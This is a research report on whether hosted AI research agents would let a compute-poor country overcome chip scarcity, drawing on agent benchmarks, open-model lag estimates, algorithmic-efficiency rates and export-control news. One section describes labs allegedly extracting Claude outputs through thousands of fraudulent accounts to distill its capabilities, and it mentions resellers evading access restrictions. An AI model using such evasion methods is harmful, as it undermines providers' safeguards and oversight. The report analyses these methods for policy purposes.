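The choice of problem probably explains part of the difference between METR's result and TasteVal's. TasteVal's tasks are new, so easy gains remain for whoever tries the obvious methods first. In the NanoGPT contest, people had already made training 31 times faster by March 2026. METR reviewed the 77 records up to then and found four that the contest credits to AI agents working with a human partner. One of these agents discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, an error people had missed for months. METR judged all four contributions shallow or moderate in depth, but noted that a random sample of four recent human records might look much the same. Nobody disclosed how much compute the agents used or how many of their attempts failed.

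Newer models have come closer to the best human results. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 models in an optimizer-only version of the contest. The starting point is 3,290 and the human record is 2,600, where lower is better.

| Model | Best result after 24 hours | Best result overall | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
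| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

No model beat the human record, but that record is the combined work of many people, while each model's result comes from a single run. Fable 5.1 has since replaced Fable 5, and the table doesn't include Opus 5.5. These are each model's best results from runs of different lengths, so they are better evidence of what a model can achieve than of how efficiently it uses chips.

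The open model Kimi K3 did about as well in the contest as Opus 5, which matters for a provider that wants to offer access in exchange for restraint. But on TasteVal, where compute is limited, Kimi K3's multiplier was about a third of Opus 5's. Open models may therefore be a good replacement for hosted agents only when chips are plentiful.

### Studies of wasted compute

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a decision close to the country's hardest one, which is how to divide a small budget between small and large trials. In its standard test of methods for training language models, an agent can run three full-size trials with a model of 345 million parameters. In a variant that tested this decision, the agent could use the compute of two full-size trials however it chose, on models as small as 51 million parameters. If every trial used the same amount of text,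 that compute would be enough for two full-size trials or 13 of the smallest.

Most of the agents did worse when they had this choice. Opus 4.6 spent its budget faster and faster and still ended with a lower score. GPT-5.4 was the only one to improve, and it used little of the budget. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked the judgment to choose informative experiments and to tell when a small-scale result would hold at a larger scale.

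The other three models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Newer models have replaced all five. TasteVal also scores Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 far below human experts, at 0.40 and 0.21. But TasteVal doesn't include a choice between scales, so the better results of Opus 5.5 don't show that it would make that choice well.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five award-winning papers from 2025, removed the new method from each, and asked agents to beat the older methods that remained. An agent based on GPT-5 succeeded in one of 15 runs. Its progress usually stopped after about nine hours. When the best run on each task got another 12 hours and another $10 for the model, most of the extra time went into retries.

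A version that could run several experiments at once did even worse. In one run, it started three training runs, saw that their logs were empty, assumed they had failed and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. In another, it kept checking a job for more than ten minutes without noticing that the job had stalled. Garikaparthi and colleagues also looked at more than 20 runs on one of the problems and found that every agent had proposed a variation of the same basic method. If a country rents a thousand agents, they may all propose the same experiment.

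Garikaparthi and colleagues used older agents, GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and TasteVal gives the first two a multiplier of 0.12. Newer agents seem to plateau later. On TasteVal, only 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved after 30 hours of chip time, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. In Prime Intellect's runs, Fable 5 made about half of its total progress after the first day. METR's agents also ran experiments in parallel without a collapse like GPT-5's.

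Agents waste some compute because of flaws in the software around the model, which can be fixed without improving the model. Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, studied agents that explore many versions of a program at once. Because the agents didn't carry lessons from one branch to another, 46% of the bugs one of them hit were repeats. A shared list of known errors and fixes reduced this to 7.8%. The share of attempts that ran without an error rose from 54.7% to 79%, so the same number of attempts produced about 44% more working programs.

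Au and colleagues used only GPT-5-mini, a small model now far behind the frontier, on prediction tasks that used tables of data and ran on ordinary processors. A stronger model would make fewer of these errors, so the gain would be smaller. Still, the country could make such improvements itself, and they would also work with open models.

The agent in *PrimeScientist* replaces some attempts with planning. It scored 10.3% higher than AutoResearch on 12 AI research tasks while making about half as many attempts. It tries a wide range of plans at first and concentrates on the most promising ones as its budget runs out. The budget covers tokens but not chip time.

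### What a provider should assume

The studies of wasted compute mostly describe models that TasteVal also finds much worse than experts, so they don't contradict its result for Opus 5.5, but they show how recent the change is. The evidence that agents now choose experiments better than good researchers comes mainly from one benchmark, which outsiders can't repeat because its eight tasks are secret. It is good evidence only for small experiments with clear scores.

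In the earlier example, a multiplier of 2.3 makes the crowded lab's research 1.76x as fast. At the ends of the 95% interval, the uplift is 1.1x and 2.6x. If messy problems cut the multiplier to 1.1, the uplift is about 1.09x. A country's research leaders would be unwise to plan on the higher figures. A provider that relies on the country's chip shortage as a safeguard has the opposite problem, because a high multiplier would weaken that safeguard.

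The provider also has to consider how fast the multiplier is growing. If it doubles every three months, it would reach ten about six months after Opus 5.5. The country could then do as much with its experiment chips as the provider could have done with ten times as many and human experts choosing every experiment. If doubling takes five months, the slowest rate in the interval, reaching ten would take almost a year. The trend may well not last that long, since final scores have improved much more slowly.

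Refusing access might not delay the country for long. GLM 5.3 did best of the open models on TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.59. That puts it about six months behind Opus 5.5 on the recent trend. If open models stay that far behind, the country would have an agent as good as Opus 5.5 in about six months without any agreement. But it would have to run this agent on its own chips, which would leave fewer for experiments.

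## What compute-poor labs have achieved

The open models that could replace hosted agents come mostly from Chinese labs, which have far fewer chips than OpenAI or Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. US export controls stop Chinese labs from buying as many advanced chips as they want, so their results are the closest thing to a natural experiment on research with scarce compute.

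Comparing Chinese and American labs doesn't isolate the effect of scarce chips, because the labs also differ in revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Some Chinese labs rent chips abroad or use smuggled ones, so outsiders can't tell exactly how little compute they have. Several have also allegedly used American models despite a ban, so their record doesn't show what a lab can achieve with few chips and no access to those models. Published comparisons also use whichever Chinese or open model is best at the time, and a country with only one serious lab would probably do worse than the best of half a dozen.

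### Good models from small training runs

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1, with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. It guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1, which came out a few months earlier. That guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on an existing model, GPT-4o, and used little extra compute to teach it to reason.

The table gives training compute for later models, using data Epoch AI published with its comparison of open and closed models. The last column is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

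| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Share of GPT-5's compute | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 32% | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5% | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 6% | 142.2 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Aug 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 100% | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | Sept 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 23% | 144.9 |
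| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 6% | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | Dec 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 7% | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Jan 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 9% | 148.2 |

Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of it with about an eleventh of the training compute. Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative, but even if GPT-5 had used only half the estimated amount, Kimi K2.5 would have used less than a fifth as much as GPT-5. A lab can also use a lot of compute badly. xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5, even though Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 86 times its figure for Kimi K2.5.

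DeepSeek's models gained 13 points in a year, more than half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while their training compute rose by only 27%. About nine of those points came in the first five months, when DeepSeek added reasoning, which OpenAI had done first. So a limit on the size of training runs wouldn't by itself stop a lab's models from improving quickly, at least while there are big new methods to copy. But these figures leave out the experiments behind each model, and a country with hosted agents would expect to gain most in experiments.

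### How many months behind

The four-month lag that Epoch AI found for open models in the first five months of 2026 depends on a lenient rule. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model's main estimate to be higher would raise the average lag to six months. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

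The lag again looks longer on tests that labs can't prepare for. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The model was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report. It scored 97% on public math contest problems, compared with 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

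The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models lagged the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks in July 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's four-month-old Opus 4.6 on short tasks that each test a particular skill. In simulated attacks on whole networks, which take many steps, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025, so the gap in cyber skills had narrowed. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities.

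The same model can look level with the frontier or far behind it, depending on the test. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites and apps. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind on cyberattacks. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tests of exploiting software flaws, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in an average of 20.

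Later measurements disagree on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber skills. The same month, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper China Daily, put the overall performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

However, a percentage gap in scores is little guide to how many months one model is behind another. On one index in June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best closed model scored 60, a gap of 15%. But yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that a closed model had first reached GLM-5.2's level only 3.4 months earlier.

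Tang Jie, one of Z.ai's leaders, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may actually be widening. His remark deserves some weight because a company that sells models has little to gain from admitting this. But he gives no measurement and doesn't separate the effect of scarce chips from that of scarce money or a lack of new methods. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. He blamed export controls, immature domestic chips and an American crackdown on labs that train their models on other models' outputs.

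### Learning from a stronger model's outputs

Even without using a strong model for research, a lab can save compute by training its own model to imitate the strong model's answers. People usually call this distillation, although the term originally meant training on the probabilities a model assigns to every possible output, which outsiders rarely see.

The method works because a stronger model finds correct solutions in fewer attempts. If a lab's own model solves a certain kind of programming task once in a hundred attempts, the lab needs about a hundred attempts to get each success to train on. With a stronger model that succeeds half the time, it needs only about two, and those run on the provider's chips. The lab can then run the resulting code, discard the failures and train on the rest.

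According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese labs did this with Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens, so the third column of the table assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Anson Ho takes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

| Lab | Exchanges | Implied tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
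| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | Tool use, coding, operating computers |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | Coding agents, coordinating tools |

For comparison, DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of R1's output to train several smaller models. The amount of Claude output that MiniMax allegedly collected would be more than thirty times as large, while the amount DeepSeek allegedly collected would be less than half as large. But DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers, and those grades could guide reinforcement learning. Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests that MiniMax highly valued the newest capabilities.

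Anthropic competes with these labs and supports export controls, and outsiders can't check its account data. There is some independent evidence, but it is weak. Analysts have compared the words and phrases that different models overuse, and the patterns suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's. Ho isn't sure how much this proves, partly because he has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's data.

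Ho's estimate that training on another model's outputs (distillation) saves several-fold in compute comes from a few rough comparisons. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, after DeepSeek trained them on R1's outputs, reached a given score on graduate-level science questions with several times less pretraining compute, and on a mathematics test with orders of magnitude less. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but other parts of its training also helped, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models may be several times smaller than the models they learned from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

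The savings shrink as the learner gets smaller. The table shows R1 and four Qwen models trained on its outputs.

| Model | Active parameters | Contest mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
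| Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. He thinks distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but worse in general, and that a lab still needs to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get good reasoning in many settings. Providers can also keep their best models away from potential imitators. Distillation saves the most compute for a lab that wants only a narrow capability, so scarce compute is a weaker barrier to copying a single dangerous skill.

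Hosted research agents would give a country plenty of training data. If its thousand researchers spent $2.4 million a day on agents, at Sol's prices and with the earlier example's mix of reading and writing, the agents would write about 28 billion tokens a day. That would match MiniMax's alleged total in about five working days. Much of this text would be repetitive and about AI research, so it would be less useful than the same amount of carefully chosen text, but it might be very good for training a model to do AI research.

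ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now conceal their models' full reasoning, which gives distillers less to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find workarounds. ChinaTalk also describes a distillation campaign by Alibaba in September 2026 with 151 million exchanges, more than nine times as many as the three earlier campaigns combined.

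An agent's actions are harder to hide than its reasoning. When a customer's computer runs the code and tests, the customer sees every edit and command. If a strong research agent is hosted elsewhere but runs its experiments on a country's own cluster, the country would always get a record of which experiments the agent chose and in what order.

### Why the lag is short

Limited compute alone wouldn't put Chinese labs years behind, which helps explain why they lag by only six or seven months. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, IFP expects this advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

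A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to a little over three months of lead. The 6.5 months recovered through distillation are therefore equivalent to two doublings, or a fourfold saving in compute, which is consistent with Ho's "several-fold". Both estimates draw on the same experiments with R1, so they aren't independent. At the same rate, a country with a tenth of the provider's compute would be about 11 months behind without distillation and about four months behind with it.

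IFP's estimate implies a lag of 6.5 months, almost exactly what observers measure. If the estimate is right, talent, copying and hidden compute explain very little, which seems unlikely.

Some evidence suggests that talent helps explain these achievements. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese universities taught over half of the world's leading AI researchers as undergraduates, and a growing number now stay in the country to work. Chinese labs also do well when compute is similar. In the summer of 2025, Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 145.8 on Epoch AI's index after a training run of 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Days later, OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, trained with slightly more compute, which scored 140.8. However, the margins of error overlap, and OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model it was giving away.

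Labs can copy in many ways besides rebuilding a published method. ChinaTalk points out that frontier labs pay a premium for the newest datasets and training environments, which their makers often sell more widely and much more cheaply months later. A lab that waits and pays a tenth of the price can spend the rest on something else. Waiting helps labs that are content to follow, and it could keep them a fairly steady distance behind for years. But distillation could produce the same steady lag, so we can't infer the cause from the lag alone.

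Distillation should make a model's results more uneven, with better scores on the tasks the lab collected answers for than on others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse on cyber exploits than on other tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weak results on private tests are also consistent with distillation. But a model tuned to public benchmarks would show the same weakness, even if the lab had never used a rival's outputs.

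The amount of compute is also uncertain. Ho says there isn't enough data on labs' overall compute budgets, and the known budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai are a poor guide to those of much larger companies such as Alibaba or ByteDance. If the true compute gap were eightfold instead of sixteenfold, IFP's rule would predict a lead of about ten months, leaving only three or four months to be explained by other factors. Anthropic attributes the short lag to export-control evasion and distillation, both of which it campaigns against, and argues that stopping them could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

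A provider considering an agreement would draw a different lesson from each explanation. If talented researchers got more out of their chips, good agents might do the same for a country without such researchers. If the labs mainly copied, they gained most from methods that were already spreading, and access to agents might add less. If they relied on distillation, ordinary access to a strong model narrows the gap, even if nobody uses it as a research agent. If they had more chips than outsiders thought, their success is weaker evidence that a lab can make up for a shortage of compute.

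### Too early for strong research agents

Compute-poor labs achieved almost all of these results without agents that can choose experiments well. Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June 2026, was still slightly less efficient on TasteVal than the best human experts. The labs that released GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in June and July had therefore done most of the research for those models before any publicly available agent could beat the best human experts, even on small problems.

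Open models were weaker still. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as Anthropic's products. They date the change to the summer of 2026. Before then, a Chinese lab that wanted a good research agent had to get around the American companies' restrictions.

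Some researchers at Chinese labs may have used Claude. ChinaTalk describes a gray market of Chinese resellers that provide it through foreign accounts. Anthropic's accusations concern training on Claude's outputs, but a lab's staff could also have used Claude to write code for their experiments. So Chinese labs can't serve as a comparison group without agents for American labs.

If agents give compute-rich labs a growing advantage, the lag should lengthen from late 2026. Ahmed's figure of nine months would fit that prediction, but the crackdown on distillation and tighter limits on chips came at the same time and could also explain it. A lab with few chips in a country where providers sell their agents openly would make a better test. Ho mentions France's Mistral AI as a relatively compute-poor lab. If such labs can use American agents for their research and begin to catch up with Chinese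 labs that have similar compute but weaker agents, that would be some of the first direct evidence that agents help labs get more out of scarce chips.

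## How long compute scarcity lasts

Compute can be scarce in two ways. Under fixed scarcity, a recipient has too little compute to train a model with a particular capability, such as breaking into computer networks without human help. Under relative scarcity, it has less compute than the provider. Fixed scarcity can end while relative scarcity gets worse, since a lab that trails the frontier by seven months still reaches the same capabilities seven months later.

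Suppose a dangerous capability takes ten times as much training compute as the country has. Suppose also that the country gets no new chips, algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and the provider's compute doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how long deals to restrain AI can last, assumes the same growth rate for installed compute. OpenAI's capacity grew at a similar rate in 2025, about 4.5-fold by Epoch AI's estimates.

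| Years from now | Compute the capability takes, relative to the country's | Provider's compute, relative to the country's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 40 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 160 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 640 |

Early in the third year, the country can train the dangerous model, even though the provider has more than 160 times as much compute. A provider that tracked only the compute gap would wrongly think its safeguard was getting stronger.

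The research gap grows more slowly than the chip gap. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research by equally capable models. At that rate, a 16-fold increase in the compute gap, from 10 to 160, would widen the research gap fourfold.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Over the same period, the training compute of the best models rose nearly 5,000-fold, and compute accounted for 80–90% of their performance.

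The two largest figures should be treated with some caution. Small developers may have tuned their models to this kind of test or trained them on stronger models' outputs. The 5,000-fold rise in compute also looks too high for the two models the paper compares, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B used about 8 × 10²³ operations, and Epoch AI's assumptions about GPT-4.5's cluster imply at most about 700 times that. Even a 700-fold increase would far exceed the 7.5-fold efficiency gain that Mertens and colleagues found across all developers.

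### The time to a fixed capability

The time until fixed scarcity ends depends on three numbers. The shortfall, S, is the training compute that the capability takes today divided by the compute the recipient can put into one run. Algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e each year, and the recipient's compute by a factor of c. After t years, the capability takes S/e^t times the recipient's original compute, and the recipient has c^t times its original compute. The two are equal when (e·c)^t = S, which gives

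t = ln S / ln(e·c)

The table shows the result in years.

| Yearly efficiency gain (e) | Tenfold shortfall, no new chips | Tenfold shortfall, compute doubles yearly | Hundredfold shortfall, no new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| 6x | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 16x | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 60x | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The wait grows with the logarithm of the shortfall, so a hundredfold shortfall lasts only twice as long as a tenfold one. Taking chips away from a recipient therefore adds only a short delay. If export controls halved a country's compute and it then got no new chips, its wait would grow by about eight months at 3x a year, five months at 6x and three months at 16x.

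A determined recipient could also shorten the wait by moving its chips from experiments to a final training run. In the country's budget with hosted agents, 26,000 chips do final training runs and 104,000 do experiments. If the tenfold shortfall applies to the 26,000, using all 130,000 for one final run would cut it to twofold. At 3x a year, the country would then wait less than eight months instead of 25. Its experiments would stop during the run, but a government that wanted one particular capability might accept that.

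The formula leaves out the training run, which could add three months or more. It also assumes that better algorithms save as much compute in the country's runs as in larger ones. If algorithmic efficiency rose 1.5x a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues give for small-scale training, a tenfold shortfall would last 5.7 years, though the country's runs are probably large enough to gain more than that.

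### Where the rates come from

The rate of 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Its starting point is a scaling law that predicts how badly a model does at predicting text:

error = a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. In the study's equation, newer models behave as if N and D were larger than they are, by factors that grow exponentially with the release date. With the growth rates that best fit 231 models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7x reduction per year (95% interval about 1.8x to 6.3x).

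This method covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, so it leaves out later stages such as teaching a model to reason. It also assumes that all labs have equally good algorithms at any given time. Anson Ho, one of its lead authors, acknowledges in his Epoch AI essay that this could bias the result in either direction. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that growth could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

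The rate of 6x comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed

capability = k · ln(training compute) + q

The variable q is the quality of a model's algorithms, and k measures how much capability extra compute adds when the algorithms stay the same. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. Among frontier models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

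Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it changes the result a lot. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4x a year and the Llama 3.1 family 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues also assume that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this.

The highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which favors strict limits on AI development. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the post tracks the least compute any model had used to reach that score and measures how fast that minimum fell. The median rate was 16x a year, and an average that gave more weight to scores with better data was about 60x. The post's overall estimate was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

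The rates for single scores ranged from 2x to 30,000x, which suggests a lot of noise. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had made the starting points too high. The author removed both and still got a median of 16x, though the average fell to 44x. The reader accepted this but still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to inference. The reader nevertheless forecast that the training compute needed for one high score would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, while the author forecast 20-fold.

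The methods differ mainly in what they count as progress. The 3x estimate covers only pre-training. The 6x estimate includes later stages of training but leaves out distilled models. The MIRI post counts distilled models too, because it estimates how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached.

A country that wants a fixed capability is in the same position as such a developer and will use whatever methods work. The MIRI post therefore addresses the most relevant question, but it measures benchmark scores, which are easier to reach with little compute than a capability nobody has published tests for. Ho's best guess for all training is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. At that rate, a tenfold compute shortfall lasts one year, and across his interval it lasts between seven months and 3.3 years.

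Models also get cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that, after adjusting for better hardware, the cost of running open models at a fixed level of performance fell 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, if the country needed 31,000 chips to run its own agents, it would need fewer than 10,000 to run equally good ones a year later. A provider of hosted agents therefore can't count on the recipient's own agents staying expensive to run.

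### How access shortens the wait

The country's own research also affects e. If agents make that research u times as fast, each year brings u years' worth of efficiency gains, and e becomes e^u:

t = ln S / (u · ln e + ln c)

But a country that is behind gets some of its gains from published methods and other labs' models, which its own agents don't speed up. The table gives the wait in months for a tenfold shortfall, assuming no new chips and e = 3. The crowded lab gains an uplift of 1.6x from ten times the labor, and the 3.2x uplift also includes a compute multiplier of 2.3.

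| Research uplift (u) | All gains from the country's own research | Half of the gains from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 25 | 25 |
| 1.6x | 16 | 19 |
| 3.2x | 8 | 12 |

On these assumptions, compute scarcity would last 25 months as a safeguard without access to agents, and access would shorten that by 6 to 17 months. A provider that relied on the 25-month figure when deciding to grant access would overestimate how long the safeguard would last.

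The effect of a single grant of agents may fade, however. When Whitfill and colleagues include labor in their model, the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is

(λ/β) · [(1−α) · growth of experiment compute + α · growth of labor]

A one-time tenfold jump in labor therefore speeds up progress only for a while. To keep the faster pace, the country would need more agents every year, or better ones. The same equation is also a reason to doubt using e = 3 for a country with no new chips, because the world achieved that rate while its experiment compute was growing fast. But even a temporary boost could last for most of a one- or two-year wait.

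*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that this feedback endangers any agreement that limits training runs by their compute. As efficiency improves, governments have to keep lowering the limit and eventually monitor small clusters too. Barnett thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would therefore require some limits on research. Inspectors could track human researchers and interview them about their work, but that would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research.

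### Licensed exports

New chips raise c. The best-documented case is China, which can get chips through licensed imports, rented data centers abroad, smuggling and its own factories.

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. From January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, judged applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including independent testing, a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to US customers. In July a US official still called these exports "minimal".

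Nvidia's shipments of licensed chips to China then grew quickly. In the quarter that ended on October 25, it sold $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, under these licenses. That is about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had stopped the shipments, but gave no reason.

China's government had also limited imports of the chips. According to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology.

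Those 600,000 H200 chips could ease scarcity suddenly. An H200 has the same processing performance as an H100, so the stock equals about a third of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. If the country in the example received it, its compute would rise from 174,000 to 774,000 H100-equivalents, and its tenfold shortfall would immediately shrink to 2.2-fold. If its compute then grew 3x a year, the remaining shortfall would close in about nine months.

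### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have probably gotten more computing power by renting it than through licensed chip imports. From October 2023, US rules barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were for a Chinese company, but the rules didn't expressly cover renting out their computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers, as companies built data centers there to serve Chinese customers.

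A US rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for advanced chips in any data center worldwide that gives companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this limit at about 750 H100s. Data centers that already exceed it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule doesn't apply to the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

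The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is about five or six times the yearly rate of Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the October quarter. The forecast gives only a rough idea of how much rented compute China could lose, because the rule also requires licenses for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, no matter who uses them.

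The limit still leaves room for a substantial training run. In about seven and a half months, 750 H100s could do as much computation as Epoch AI estimates was used to train Kimi K2.5, assuming each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The limit applies to one data center or several linked ones, so a company might also rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. That would suit small experiments better than a large training run, and research agents are currently best at small experiments.

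The rule may not last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing power. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. It now says the 2023 rule already banned renting to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the new rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

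The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the US had never enforced. A country outside the restricted groups can therefore be short of chips only because it lacks money or a place in the queue, and it could end the shortage by buying more.

### Smuggling and domestic chips

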